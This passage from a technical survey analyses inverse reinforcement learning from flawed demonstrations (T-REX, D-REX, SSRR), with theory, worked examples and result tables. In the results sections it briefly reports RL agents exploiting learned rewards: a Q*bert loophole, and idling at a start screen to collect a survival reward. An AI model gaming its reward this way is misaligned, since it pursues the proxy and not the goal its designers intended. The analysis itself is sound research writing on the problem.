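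The difference has no effect as long as the agent can reach the best state. If the environment changes so that it can't, an agent with the 1, 0, 0 reward has no reason to avoid the far worse of the other two states.

Castro and colleagues illustrated this on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, but the optimal policy's behaviour did not reveal the difference. Given four policies in ranked order, their method learned to prefer the even rows. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which was given only the optimal policy, did not. Castro and colleagues report that their method's policies performed at least 20% better. However, the ranked set included the optimal policy, and they had designed the other three to differ in which rows they used. The experiment shows that bad examples can reveal parts of the reward that good ones don't, but not that a learner can do without good ones.

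Proposition 2 is easiest to see geometrically. If the reward is linear in the features, each possible reward is a point $w$ in a space with one dimension per feature. Ranking trajectory $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$ requires

$$w\cdot\big(\mu(\tau_j)-\mu(\tau_i)\big) > 0,$$

where $\mu(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature counts. This condition keeps the weights on one side of a plane through the origin and discards the rest, so each comparison leaves a *half-space*. Several comparisons leave the region where their half-spaces overlap. Brown and colleagues measure *reward ambiguity* by the volume of that region, with a limit on the size of $w$ so that the volume is finite.

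Knowing the optimal policy also gives one half-space for each comparison between that policy and another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof that the optimal policies narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards that share them. A total ranking of all policies contains the same comparisons plus those among the inferior policies. Extra half-spaces can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged, so a total ranking leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy (Proposition 2).

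The cart example shows how much the extra comparisons can narrow the possible weights. From knowing that a clean 10-metre drive is optimal, the learner can infer that metres are not bad and knocks are not good, which leaves a quarter of all possible directions for the pair of weights $(w_m, w_k)$. The ranking of the three flawed drives implied that a knock cancels out between 2 and 4 metres of progress, which leaves a wedge of 12.5 degrees out of 360, or 3.5%.

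Both sets of weights make the clean drive the best one in the original corridor, so the narrower set does not help there. It helps in a corridor where a door blocks the way and the cart must knock it to continue. If there are 5 metres beyond the door, knocking is the better choice under every weight in the wedge, which is correct because 5 − 3 is positive. Knowing only that the clean drive was optimal in the original corridor is not enough to determine whether the cart should knock the door.

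Proposition 2 assumes a ranking of every policy, including the optimal one, so it does not guarantee this advantage for a ranking of a few poor demonstrations. Suppose the cart's three drives had covered 6, 5 and 4 metres, all without a knock. Ranking them would show only that covering more metres is better. Half of all weight directions would still fit the ranking, including some that reward knocking. In general, if a feature has the same count in every demonstration, comparing the demonstrations does not limit its weight.

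### How quickly comparisons narrow the reward

According to Corollary 1 of the D-REX paper, $k$ random comparisons reduce the ambiguity about the reward to $1/2^k$ of its original size, so seven comparisons remove more than 99% of it.

To derive this, Brown and colleagues imagine a large but finite set of wrong rewards and assume that the possible comparisons eliminate each of them equally often. Each random comparison then removes half of the remaining wrong rewards. This assumption fails for rewards close to the true one. The share of comparisons that eliminate a wrong reward ranges from all of them, when its weights point in the opposite direction to the true weights, to almost none, when its weights are only slightly off.

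With two features, the probability that a comparison eliminates some wrong weights can be calculated exactly. Suppose the wrong weights point at an angle $\theta$ from the true weights. The direction of a comparison is the difference between the two trajectories' feature counts. If the comparison is correct, this direction lies within 90 degrees of the true weights. Assume that it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that half-circle. The comparison eliminates the wrong weights if its direction is more than 90 degrees from them. This is true in a part of the half-circle $\theta$ degrees wide, so the probability of elimination is $p=\theta/180°$.

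Weights that are 90 degrees off face elimination with probability one half, as the corollary assumes. Weights that are 9 degrees off face it with probability one twentieth. The probability of surviving $k$ independent comparisons is $(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all directions, the expected share of directions left is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Three comparisons leave a quarter of the ambiguity, rather than the eighth that would remain if each comparison halved it. Removing 99% takes 99 comparisons rather than seven. The first comparison removes half of the wrong weights, but the tenth removes only one eleventh of those left, because the remaining wrong weights are the hardest to tell from the true weights.

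With more features, each of the first few comparisons comes closer to halving the ambiguity. In three dimensions, the same calculation leaves about 20% of it after three comparisons. Progress still slows eventually, because the remaining weights are again concentrated around the true ones.

A ranked list also contains fewer independent comparisons than it seems to. For a linear reward, the 11 comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of twelve demonstrations imply the other 55, because if each trajectory has a higher return than the one below it, it also has a higher return than everything further down.

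Well-placed comparisons can rule out many more reward directions than random ones. The cart's three drives provide only two independent comparisons, which on average would leave a third of the directions. They left 3.5% because the short drive happened to trade metres against knocks at close to the true rate. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random comparisons under the true reward, and D-REX generates its comparisons with noise instead. How much those comparisons narrow the directions depends on how the noisy trajectories differ from each other.

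### Theory for flawed experts

IRL with several imperfect experts could use other information in place of a ranking, but without any such information, the experts' flaws limit accuracy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a method that assumes $K$ optimal experts. If each expert's return can differ from the optimal return by up to $\epsilon$, the upper bound on the recovered reward's error grows by $2K\epsilon$. Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce this term.

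Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume that the learner has an optimal expert, some worse experts, and an upper limit on how far each worse expert falls short of the optimal one. In their simplest example, if the optimal expert takes action A in some state and an expert who falls short by at most 0.2 takes action B, the reward for A can exceed the reward for B by at most 0.2. From a ranking, the learner could infer only that B is worse, whereas this limit also rules out rewards that make B much worse.

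The worse experts help only where they take actions that the optimal expert never takes, because the new limits apply only to those actions. The limits must also be tight enough to rule out some rewards. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning the set of compatible rewards is at least as hard as with a single expert, and can require much more data if the worse experts choose their actions very unpredictably.

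Kim and colleagues study the setting T-REX and D-REX are meant for, in which there is no optimal expert. They assume a known upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. They prove that if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is also close to optimal under every reward they keep.

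They also prove a version that doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. For every badly wrong reward, it requires at least one demonstrator whose limit rules that reward out. A limit does this if the demonstrator's shortfall is already close to it under a correct reward and would be larger under the wrong one. So poor demonstrations can in principle be enough to recover the reward, but only if someone knows almost exactly how far each demonstrator falls short, which is much more than knowing their order.

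Recovery in this sense does not ensure a good policy, because a constant reward meets all of Kim and colleagues' constraints and makes every policy optimal. They recognise this problem and add further criteria for choosing among the rewards that meet the constraints. They also point out that Theorem 1, by contrast, guarantees a better policy but not recovery of the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal.

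### Predicted returns and true returns

None of these results guarantees that a neural network trained on a dozen recordings will correctly score trajectories better than those recordings. Brown and colleagues tested this in the T-REX paper by collecting trajectories of widely varying quality, including some much better than the best demonstration, and plotting each one's return under the learned reward against its ground-truth return.

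The predictions were accurate for five of the eight Atari games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and much less accurate for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Space Invaders, the network predicted the highest reward for a screen with all the aliens destroyed, a better result than any demonstration had achieved.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five games where its predictions were accurate, but also in Pong and Q\*bert, where they were not. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner or loser. On Q\*bert, the agent found a repeatable way to lure Coily, an enemy, into jumping off the edge of the board. T-REX also beat the best demonstration on Ant at stage 1, despite the weaker correlation. In these tests, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator whenever the learned reward extrapolated accurately, and sometimes when it did not.

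The choice of test trajectories limits what such plots can establish. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test for D-REX, the better trajectories came from agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. Those agents visit the kinds of states that a good policy visits, so the plots test the learned reward on those states but not on the states that an agent will seek out when it optimises that reward. The error term in Theorem 1 depends on both kinds of state.

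The HalfCheetah results show how far a policy can improve while staying close to what the demonstrator did. As the demonstrating agent trained, it first learned to crawl and later tried to move upright. From the stage 1 demonstrations, T-REX learned a similar but faster crawl. From stage 2, it learned a faster and somewhat steadier version of the best demonstration's gait. It learned what Brown and colleagues call a near-optimal gait only from stage 3, where the demonstrations were much better though still flawed.

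The stage 1 result has two possible explanations. The learned reward may have scored a fast crawl as highly as an upright run, because the ranking included only crawls. Alternatively, the reward may have scored running higher, but PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, may have converged on crawling before it found anything better. The strong correlation in the stage 1 plot fits the second explanation, but a policy trained with PPO on the true reward travelled much further, so PPO can find a much faster gait. Scoring both the fast crawl and a good run with the learned reward would distinguish the two explanations, but the T-REX paper does not report that comparison.

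## Making the ranking by adding noise (D-REX)

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which takes effort and is hardest when they are all about equally good. D-REX, by Brown and colleagues, starts from unranked demonstrations and produces the worse runs itself. It imitates the demonstrator, adds varying amounts of noise to the imitation, and assumes that more noise makes a worse run. The rest of the method, including the loss, is the same as T-REX. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) includes T-REX in its experiments but leaves out D-REX because D-REX changes only where the ranked runs come from.

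### The algorithm

D-REX has five steps:

1. Train a cloned policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a list of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, run the clone several times, replacing its action at every step with a random one with probability ε.
3. Rank every run above all runs with a higher ε. Runs from the same level count as equal.
4. Train a reward network on snippets of these runs with the pairwise ranking loss.
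5. Train a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

T-REX can learn from video alone, but the first step of D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions, as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* points out. Brown and colleagues suggest that cloning from observations could remove this requirement, but leave it to future work.

In the MuJoCo tasks, a random action is a set of joint commands drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In the Atari games, it is drawn uniformly from the $|A|$ available actions, including the one the clone chose. The clone's choice is therefore still taken with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A|$, which is 62.5% with four actions and ε = 0.5.

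For MuJoCo, Brown and colleagues did 5 runs at each of 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95. For Atari, they did 20 runs at each of 5 levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Both schedules give 100 runs. Pairing runs from different levels gives 4,750 ranked pairs for MuJoCo and 4,000 for Atari, compared with at most 66 from the dozen recordings that T-REX used. More runs require only simulator time, so the amount of ranked data has no fixed limit.

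The clone needs little data. Brown and colleagues trained it on a single run of 1,000 steps for each MuJoCo task and on 10 demonstrations for each Atari game. For each MuJoCo task, they then trained three reward networks, each on its own 5,000 pairs of snippets up to 50 steps long, and averaged the networks' outputs. For Atari, they drew 40,000 pairs of snippets 50 to 200 frames long. PPO then trained the final policy for 1 million steps on MuJoCo and 50 million frames on Atari.

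D-REX uses noise to learn which features matter. A feature that becomes more common as ε rises is probably bad, and one that becomes rarer is probably good. Brown and colleagues add that a feature that is equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward, so the learner can ignore it.

### Why noise should make the clone worse

The ranking is only as good as the assumption that more noise means a lower return. Brown and colleagues support it with an argument about wrong actions. Suppose that each state has $|A|$ possible actions, exactly one of which is best, and that the clone picks the best one with probability β. With probability 1 − ε the clone's own action goes ahead, and it is wrong with probability 1 − β. With probability ε a random action replaces it, and that is wrong with probability $(|A|-1)/|A|$. The total probability of a suboptimal action is

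$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

This is a straight line in ε with slope $\beta - 1/|A|$. It rises exactly when $\beta > 1/|A|$, meaning the clone picks the best action more often than chance.

With four actions and β = 0.6, the clone picks a wrong action 40% of the time without noise, 57.5% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 75% of the time at ε = 1. With β = 0.2, raising ε from 0 to 1 would instead reduce the share of wrong actions from 80% to 75%.

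Brown and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that $|A|$ is large, which gives $p_\varepsilon = 1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)$. Noise then adds mistakes whenever β is above zero, a condition that almost any clone meets. The simplification is poor when there are few actions. For the clone with four actions and β = 0.6, it gives a mistake probability of 1 at full noise, although a random choice is right a quarter of the time.

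The condition matters because cloning sometimes fails. Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games of simulated capture-the-flag in which a person won 47 times against a scripted opponent. A clone trained on the low-level steering commands won only 2 of 100 games against the same opponent, so adding noise could hardly make it worse. A clone trained to choose between ready-made manoeuvres such as "attack" and "guard" won 99 of 100. Crowley and colleagues used this second clone to generate noisy runs, both for their own method and for D-REX.

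The formula gives an average, but D-REX ranks individual runs. If the states in a run are independent, the number of wrong actions in $T$ steps follows a binomial distribution with mean $Tp_\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.5, the clone with β = 0.6 takes an average of 575 wrong actions in 1,000 steps, and the count for a single run is usually within about 30 of that. Raising ε by 0.05 adds only 17.5 wrong actions on average. If D-REX compared one run from each of these two levels, the noisier run would have fewer wrong actions about one time in five, making the label wrong by this measure. Levels 0.3 apart differ by an average of 105 wrong actions, so the noisier run would almost never have fewer.

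The MuJoCo noise levels are 0.05 apart, and Brown and colleagues discarded any pair of noisy runs that differed by less than 0.3 in ε. This removes nearly half of the pairs of levels. They report that discarding these pairs stabilised reward learning by eliminating "negative samples", presumably pairs ranked in the wrong order.

The derivation assumes that β is the same in every state, that each state has a single best action, and that the states in a run are independent. The last assumption is false for sequential tasks, because a wrong action changes the states that follow. The derivation also requires a finite set of actions, which the MuJoCo tasks don't have.

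A larger gap in the argument is that the number of wrong actions does not measure return. The cart loses nothing if it swerves at random in the middle of the corridor, but it loses 3 points if it does so beside an open door. Some random actions even help. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one. A clone that always makes the same choice may never do so, but a random action can launch the ball. Brown and colleagues found that clones without noise got stuck in this way in many Atari games, which is why their lowest noise level for Atari is 0.02 rather than 0. For a related reason, *PROF* (2025), which tests candidate reward functions by comparing expert demonstrations with noisy copies of them, leaves the last transition of each copy unchanged. Noise there could turn a failed run into a success.

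Brown and colleagues address the dependence between states with a known bound on compounding errors. They write it with the symbol for return, but as a statement about returns it would be trivial, since no policy beats the optimal one. It makes sense if $C$ is the total cost of a run, so that lower is better:

$$C(\pi_\varepsilon) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + T^2\big(1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\varepsilon$ is the clone with noise. The factor $T^2$ allows for a mistake at any of $T$ steps, each of which may spoil up to $T$ steps of the run. The right side grows with ε, and Brown and colleagues take this as proof that the gap between the clone and the expert grows too. But the right side only gives an upper bound, which can rise while the actual gap stays the same or shrinks.

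The bound is also very loose. If each step costs at most 1, a run of 1,000 steps can cost at most 1,000, but for β = 0.6 and no noise, the bound allows an extra cost of 400,000. It is informative only if the clone makes fewer than one mistake per run on average.

Brown and colleagues state in the main text of the D-REX paper that they have proved that, with high probability, expected return falls with each increase in noise. Their proof covers only the number of suboptimal actions, so the claim about return depends on their experiments. They cloned partly trained PPO agents on two MuJoCo tasks (Hopper and HalfCheetah) and seven Atari games, then averaged each clone's return at each noise level over 5 runs for MuJoCo and 20 for Atari. The average fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched a random policy's. This is good evidence for these nine tasks, but Pan and colleagues caution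 in *Imitating the Imperfect* that the pattern may not hold in more complex domains.

### What noise comparisons leave open

Even a perfectly correct ranking by noise may reveal little about the reward. Suppose the cloned policy drives the cart at three noise levels, and the features are now metres covered and bumps against the wall:

- low noise: 10 metres, 2 bumps
- medium noise: 6 metres, 4 bumps
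- high noise: 1 metre, 6 bumps

Write $w_m$ for the weight on a metre and $w_b$ for the weight on a bump. Ranking the runs by noise gives three conditions:

$$4w_m - 2w_b > 0,\qquad 5w_m - 2w_b > 0,\qquad 9w_m - 4w_b > 0.$$

The third condition is the sum of the first two, so it rules out no further weights. The first two are nearly the same, because the differences they come from, (4, −2) and (5, −2), point in directions less than 5 degrees apart. One comparison leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of weight directions. These three together leave 175, whereas the ranking of three drives in the T-REX example left 12.5.

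The weights have the right signs, rewarding metres and penalising bumps, in only 90 of the 175 degrees. In another 63 degrees, they reward both. For example, +1 per metre and +1 per bump gives the three runs 12, 10 and 7, which is the correct order. In the remaining 22 degrees, the weights penalise both. For example, −1 per metre and −3 per bump gives the runs −16, −18 and −19, also in the correct order.

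The comparisons are so similar because noise makes the cart both cover less ground and hit the wall more often. No pair of runs therefore requires the learner to weigh distance against collisions. The T-REX example did include such a pair, a short drive with no collisions and a longer one with a single collision.

If the reward is linear and both weights start at zero, training can reach only some of the remaining weights, because each gradient step on the ranking loss adds positive multiples of the three differences (4, −2), (5, −2) and (9, −4). After any number of steps, the weight on metres is positive, and the weight on bumps is negative and between 0.4 and 0.5 times as large in magnitude. Both signs are correct, as expected from Brown and colleagues' reasoning about features.

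The exchange rate, however, depends on how quickly noise reduces the metres travelled and adds bumps, not on the true penalty for a bump. If that penalty is equivalent to 3 metres, an agent trained on this reward will accept a bump to gain one more metre, losing 2 points each time. A deep network may learn differently from a linear reward, but the comparisons give it no more information about the exchange rate.

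Individual runs vary around the average for their noise level, so in some pairs one run will have both more metres and more bumps than the other. Such pairs could in principle reveal the exchange rate between metres and bumps. But D-REX labels these pairs by noise level too, so the label records which run had less noise, whether or not that run was better.

When one feature accounts for most of the return, its weight relative to the other features hardly matters. This may be why D-REX did so well on HalfCheetah, where it is enough to learn that faster is better and keep increasing speed.

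### Results

Brown and colleagues used partly trained PPO agents as demonstrators, which played much better than a random policy but much worse than a fully trained one. The table gives ground-truth returns. For the clone, GAIL and D-REX, each figure is an average over 20 runs with the best of three random seeds.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
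| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 |

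D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, without anyone ranking the recordings. On HalfCheetah, its return was about five times the demonstration's, even though the clone's average return was negative and most of the ranked runs must therefore have been poor. The training pairs also drew on the original demonstrations, which may have helped.

GAIL scored higher than D-REX on Hopper, so this task provides as little evidence about the value of ranking as it did in the T-REX experiments. D-REX's returns had a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574, which suggests a mixture of long runs and early falls.

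The Atari results are stronger than the averages alone suggest. Brown and colleagues also report each trained policy's lowest score. In five of the seven games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest), D-REX's lowest score was higher than the best demonstration's, for example 62 against 59 in Breakout. A few lucky scores cannot explain this, although choosing the best seed still favours D-REX.

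The result for Space Invaders is less certain. D-REX's average score was 193 points above the best demonstration, with a standard deviation of 501 over 20 games. That lead is less than two standard errors, even without correcting for choosing the best of three seeds. D-REX still scored about twice as much as the average demonstration.

The Q\*bert result is weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's goal, because the agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The plain behavioral clone also beat the best demonstration in this game, without ranking or reinforcement learning.

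D-REX failed on Pong, where it lost on average to the computer opponent while both the demonstrator and the clone won. In its worst game it lost every point, for a score of −21. Training on a constant reward for staying alive also produced better results.

Brown and colleagues report that D-REX improves on the best demonstration by an average of 39% across the Atari games, excluding Q\*bert. This figure is hard to interpret because Pong scores can be negative, so the fall from 14 to −9.5 in that game counts as −168%. Without Pong, the average improvement is 81%, and more than half of that comes from Beam Rider.

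The T-REX and D-REX papers used different demonstrations and different amounts of training data, so comparing their results can't show how much performance is lost when a noise ranking replaces a true one. T-REX scored more than twice as much as D-REX in Breakout and Enduro, despite weaker demonstrations. D-REX scored more than twice as much as T-REX in Beam Rider, but from better demonstrations.

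To see what the reward networks had learned, Brown and colleagues covered one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the network responded mostly to the submarine and nearby enemies. The lowest predicted reward among the screens they examined came one frame before a shark hit the submarine. The Pong network responded to the ball and the paddles, but also to marks outside the playing field. They could not clearly interpret the pattern for Q\*bert.

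### Knowledge of the task in the implementation

Brown and colleagues describe D-REX as the first method to significantly outperform the demonstrator without rewards, human preferences or other side information. However, the Atari version includes several choices that depend on some knowledge of the games.

Like the T-REX experiments, the D-REX experiments masked the score and other signs of progress on the screen, which required someone to know which parts of each display to hide. The masked parts included the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the car's position in the race in Enduro, and the number of rescued divers in Seaquest.

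For Atari, D-REX also keeps T-REX's rule that the snippet from the better run must not start earlier than the snippet from the worse run. This rule builds in the assumption that a player's position usually improves during a game.

The strongest assumption is that doing nothing is worse than acting randomly. In early versions, the learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen indefinitely to collect it. Brown and colleagues therefore added, for each game, four 500-step runs in which the agent does nothing, and ranked them below all the others, including the fully random ones. They acknowledge that this encodes some knowledge of the domain, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in extremely risky tasks.

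In the cart example, a wrong assumption of this kind rules out the true weights. Under those weights, a bump cancels the reward for 3 metres. The three noisy drives earn 4, −6 and −17, while a cart that stands still earns 0, so only the first drive is better than standing still. Ranking the idle cart last would require the high-noise drive, with 1 metre and 6 bumps, to earn more than 0. A bump would then have to cancel the reward for less than a sixth of a metre.

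## Fitting a curve of performance against noise (SSRR)

D-REX uses the noise levels only to rank runs, not to estimate how much worse one is than another. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay object that this discards useful information, since a run with 1% random actions is probably almost as good as a clean one and a run with 50% may be nearly worthless. Their method, SSRR, estimates how performance falls as noise rises, then trains a reward to reproduce that curve.

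### The midpoint theorem

The objection rests on a theorem about three runs with noise levels $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2<\varepsilon_3$ and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed and choose the $r_2$ that minimises the pairwise ranking loss. The result is

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2},$$

whatever the noise levels are.

Comparing the middle run with the cleanest run pushes $r_2$ down, and comparing it with the noisiest run pushes $r_2$ up. Each push weakens as the reward gap between the two runs widens, so the pushes balance only when $r_2$ is at the midpoint. If a clean run scores 10 and a fully random one scores 0, a run in between scores 5, whether it has 1% noise or 50%.

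Fixing the outer returns has little effect on this argument. If all three returns start equal and can move freely, training pushes the outer two apart at the same speed and leaves the middle one halfway between them.

The theorem's weak point is that it lets the middle return vary independently of the others. In D-REX, every predicted return is a sum of outputs from the same network. A run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a clean run, so its predicted return is nearly the same. Suppose the cart covers 10 metres without noise, 9.9 metres with 1% noise and 1 metre with full noise, and the learned reward is $w$ per metre. The returns are $10w$, $9.9w$ and $w$. For any positive $w$, the middle return is about 1% of the way from the clean return to the full-noise return.

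A large network could still memorise small differences between the runs and exaggerate them, but training on snippets makes this harder. At 1% noise, a 50-step snippet has a 60% chance of containing no random actions. When the network cannot tell two snippets apart, predicting nearly equal returns minimises its expected loss. D-REX also never compared such close noise levels on the MuJoCo tasks, because it discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

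The learned returns can therefore reflect distance even though the labels do not. But they reflect how easily the network can distinguish two noise levels, which may differ from how much the noise reduces the true return. For example, a wobble in the middle of the corridor is easy to see without lowering the cart's true return. The objection is therefore partly right, although D-REX need not give 1% and 50% noise similar scores.

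### The three phases

SSRR starts with AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, instead of behavioural cloning. AIRL produces an initial reward $\tilde r$ and an initial policy $\tilde\pi$ from the demonstrations. SSRR then adds noise to this policy, as D-REX does to its clone, and records the noise level, states, actions and values of $\tilde r$ for each run. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, use 21 noise levels equally spaced between 0 and 1.

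In the second phase, SSRR adds up $\tilde r$ along each run and fits a four-parameter sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the totals by least squares:

$$\sigma(\varepsilon)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\varepsilon-x_0))}+y_0.$$

Here $c$ sets the height of the drop, $y_0$ shifts the curve up or down, $x_0$ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, and $k$ sets its steepness. The curve falls if $c$ and $k$ have opposite signs. With $c=10$, $k=-15$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$, the curve gives 9.9 at both 0% and 1% noise, 5 at 30%, 0.5 at 50% and almost 0 at 100%.

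In the third phase, SSRR trains a new reward network so that each run's predicted return matches the curve:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_\tau\Big[\Big(\sum_t \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\varepsilon_\tau)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise $\hat r_\theta$. The simulated tasks used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

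The network trains on snippets of 50 to 500 steps, each with a share of its run's target proportional to its length. In the example above, a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step run at 30% noise has a target of 0.5. This treats the reward as evenly spread over the run, which suits a steady gait better than a game decided by a few moments.

All runs at the same noise level have the same target, whether they were lucky or unlucky. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay compare the curve to a low-pass filter because it removes erratic variation in the first reward and keeps the overall trend.

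### Making the first reward cope with noise

In any single state, the noisy policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the clean policy's reward and a random action's reward, so it changes linearly with ε. The curve of total return against ε bends only because random actions change which states the agent visits later. For example, a one-legged hopper that has fallen over earns little reward no matter how good its next action is.

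AIRL's reward is least reliable in those states because a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator rarely visits them, so the discriminator has few examples of them to train on.

*Noisy-AIRL*, the version that SSRR uses, therefore adds noise to the policy while the discriminator is training. The discriminator's loss becomes

$$L_D=-\mathbb E_{\text{demos}}[\log D(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid s)}\log(1-D(s,a))\right].$$

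The fraction is an *importance weight*. The actions come from the noisy policy $\pi_\varepsilon$, but the discriminator is supposed to evaluate the policy $\pi$, so the weight reduces the influence of actions that come mostly from the noise. With four actions and 20% noise, for example, an action that $\pi$ takes with probability 0.9 occurs with probability 0.77 in the noisy runs, so its weight is 1.17. An action that $\pi$ takes with probability 0.02 occurs with probability 0.066, so its weight is 0.30.

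The weight corrects the choice of action in each state but not the earlier choices that led there. The discriminator is therefore still trained on a wider range of states, which is the purpose of adding noise. But the range is limited. In the simulated tasks, about half of the runs in each training round had no noise and the rest had between 5% and 25%, whereas the first reward is later used to score runs with up to 100%.

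### What the curve can correct

SSRR uses AIRL to learn its first reward from the same flawed demonstrations it is meant to improve on. In its simplest form, AIRL's reward measures how closely behavior resembles the demonstrator's, so random actions lower this reward whether or not they lower the true return.

SSRR can nevertheless discard many of the first reward's errors, because only four numbers pass from the first reward to the second. Two of them, $c$ and $y_0$, set the scale and offset of the target, which do not change which policy is best if all runs have the same length and the curve still falls. The useful information is in the other two, which set the position and steepness of the drop. Errors that vary between runs at the same noise level mostly average out.

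Fitting the curve does not remove errors that vary with the noise level. For example, if the demonstrator habitually steers the cart into one door, random actions sometimes make the cart miss it. This raises the true return by 3 but makes the run look less like the demonstrator's. The fitted curve then assigns those runs lower performance, and nothing in the later phases can reveal the mistake.

In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) make the general objection that adding noise to a random or malicious demonstration may not make it worse. SSRR's first reward does little to prevent this problem. If the demonstrator works against the task's goal, the closest imitation has the highest first reward but the lowest true return, so the curve slopes the wrong way.

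Like D-REX, SSRR can still outperform the demonstrator because it can learn from runs slowed by noise that faster is better. The first reward does not need to be accurate on runs better than the demonstrator's.

### How much the shape matters

To justify the sigmoid, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay used several reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies for five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, then measured the policies' true returns as noise increased. The sigmoid fitted the results with a mean $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for what they take to be D-REX's assumption. That assumption is presumably close to a straight line, because the midpoint rule spaces the returns equally when the noise levels are equally spaced.

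This is good evidence that performance often falls along an S-shaped curve, but it comes from an easier setting than SSRR's. The policies were fully trained and the returns came from the true reward, whereas SSRR has a weak policy and AIRL's estimate of the reward. The Atari curves also had only five noise levels each, and a four-parameter curve will pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily.

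Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, tested whether SSRR needs the sigmoid. They first skipped the curve and trained the second reward directly on the first reward's totals. In HalfCheetah, the three resulting policies had negative returns, between −334 and −248. In Hopper, the policies earned between 1,007 and 1,024, below the demonstrations' 1,130. These results indicate that SSRR needs some feature of the curve.

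They then replaced the sigmoid with other shapes. In one set of experiments they fitted each shape to the first reward, and in another they chose the parameters by hand. The table gives the average true return over three runs, with its standard error. For comparison, the HalfCheetah demonstration had a return of 1,085.

| Target curve | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, chosen by hand | Hopper, fitted |
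|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,149 ± 945 | 3,376 ± 638 | 1,917 ± 102 |
| Straight line | 821 ± 209 | 4,947 ± 515 | 2,447 ± 199 |
| Quadratic | 775 ± 419 | 2,521 ± 798 | 1,630 ± 340 |
| Exponential | 476 ± 881 | 2,046 ± 1,229 | 2,529 ± 315 |

The sigmoid has no consistent advantage. The highest HalfCheetah score came from the line $1-\varepsilon$, which uses nothing from the first reward and spaces the returns equally, as D-REX does according to the midpoint theorem. Cui and colleagues conclude that SSRR and D-REX probably succeed because both score noisier runs lower, and that neither the curve's exact form nor fitting it is critical.

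The straight lines also show how unstable the procedure is. The fitted line led to an average return of 821 and the hand-chosen one to 4,947. They differ only in slope and offset, which should not affect the best policy in HalfCheetah because every run has the same length. The gap must come from chance or from how the reward's scale affects training, so the table is better evidence that a sigmoid is unnecessary than of how the alternatives rank.

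Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, answer the objection about distance differently. They keep the ranking loss and assume that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference in their noise levels. They also add a loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of runs with similar noise levels and pushes apart those of runs with very different noise levels.

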